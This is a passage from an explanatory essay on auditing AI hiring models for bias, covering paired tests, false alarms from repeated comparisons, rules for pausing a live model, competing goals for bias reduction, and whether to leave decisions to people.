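Paired tests need fewer cases. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, the model gave the two candidates different answers in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,100 pairs would be enough to detect a 2-point gap. Testers can also write as many pairs as they need, however rare the group is among real applicants. But a paired test that changed only whether a candidate mentions a disability would miss the retailer's problem, because that gap comes from scores on the timed test, so an employer needs both paired tests and real results.

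Measuring more groups also produces more false alarms. If an audit makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and no real gaps exist, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant. The auditor should check any surprising result on new data before changing the model again.

### When to stop a live system

Repeated monitoring has the same problem. Suppose the retailer compares men and women every month and treats a statistically significant gap as an alarm. Even if the model treats them equally, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. If the retailer waits for two alarms in a row in the same direction before acting, the chance falls to just over 1%, but a real gap will then last at least another month.

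A sensible rule could combine the two approaches. The retailer might pause the model at once if a significant gap exceeds 10 points, and investigate smaller gaps after two alarms. For groups too small for monthly comparisons, it could add up results over a longer period and review individual complaints. The rule should also specify who can stop the model and what will replace it, because sending applications back to biased recruiters may not help.

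### What should the organisation aim for?

Most engineers try to reduce measured gaps between groups. Anyone with the data can check whether they have succeeded and compare different systems on the same scale. But developers may improve only what they measure, as in the retailer's audit. A gap of zero can also be the wrong target if the groups differ in something the employer may legitimately consider.

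Others think organisations should manage bias rather than try to eliminate it. NIST, the American government's standards agency, wrote in 2022 guidance that the risk of bias in an AI system cannot be reduced to zero. It distinguishes systemic, statistical and human bias, and recommends looking beyond data and algorithms to the social factors that influence how people develop technology. In the retailer's case, this would mean asking why the company chose a timed test and whether anyone consulted disabled people.

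In Fast Company Middle East's *We may not be able to eliminate bias in AI*, the computer scientist Emilio Ferrara recounts being offended when ChatGPT answered his request for a joke about Sicilians by implying that they smell. Yet he too warns that removing bias blindly can have unintended consequences, and thinks developers should control it to make systems fairer.

"Managing" bias can become an excuse for leaving it alone. Being unable to remove every bias does not justify keeping an 8-point gap that a company knows how to close. This approach therefore needs a stated limit on each gap and a consequence for exceeding it.

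*From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) proposes a different goal for language models. They should consider which identities might matter in a situation, explain why, ask for missing information and invite the user to correct them. The researchers argue that a model sometimes has to consider a person's identity to understand a situation. Gender, for example, affects how children express distress and how readily adults suspect autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A chatbot that ignores a child's gender could repeat clinicians' mistake of overlooking some children.

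This works better when a model gives advice than when it selects people. A parent can tell a chatbot that it has misunderstood their child, but a rejected applicant usually doesn't see the conversation in which a model ranked them. An American employer would also risk a disparate treatment claim if its model gave weight to an applicant's sex.

The evidence for bias negotiation is also limited. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed several chatbots and found that they could discuss identity with some care, but avoided hard choices, applied principles inconsistently and resorted to generic talk about fairness. A chatbot's statements about fairness also do not show how it will treat people. The researchers accept that fixed tests alone cannot show whether a model negotiates well. This limitation would also make it harder to notice if the model's bias moved.

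An organisation can still use parts of all three approaches. People affected by a hiring model can negotiate which norm it should follow. Engineers can then measure the gaps, and managers can enforce limits on them.

### Changing the decision or leaving it to people

Sometimes the best correction is to change the decision itself, as Green argues. The retailer could interview 4,000 applicants instead of 2,000, so that a low score would exclude fewer people. If each interview took half an hour, the extra interviews would take 1,000 hours of staff time. The retailer could also use the model only to find applicants whom recruiters had overlooked, though a biased model would still help some groups less.

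The retailer could also stop using a model. Columbia News Service reports that Local Law 144 has led some employers to step back from AI hiring tools. But dropping the model may only make bias harder to see, because human recruiters also discriminate and the law does not require audits of their decisions.

ITIF's *AI Bias Is Correctable. Human Bias?* (2022), an opinion article from a technology think tank, argues that AI is easier to correct than people because developers can test it systematically and have already fixed weaknesses in facial recognition. This is a good reason not to assume that human decisions are safer. But someone has to look for bias before anyone can correct it, and the record of Local Law 144 suggests that many employers do not look for it or do not publish what they find.

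The case against automating a decision is strongest when an organisation has unreliable labels, too few cases to detect a serious gap between groups, or no way to undo the harm from a wrong decision. If it leaves the decision to people for any of these reasons, it should still measure selection rates by group.
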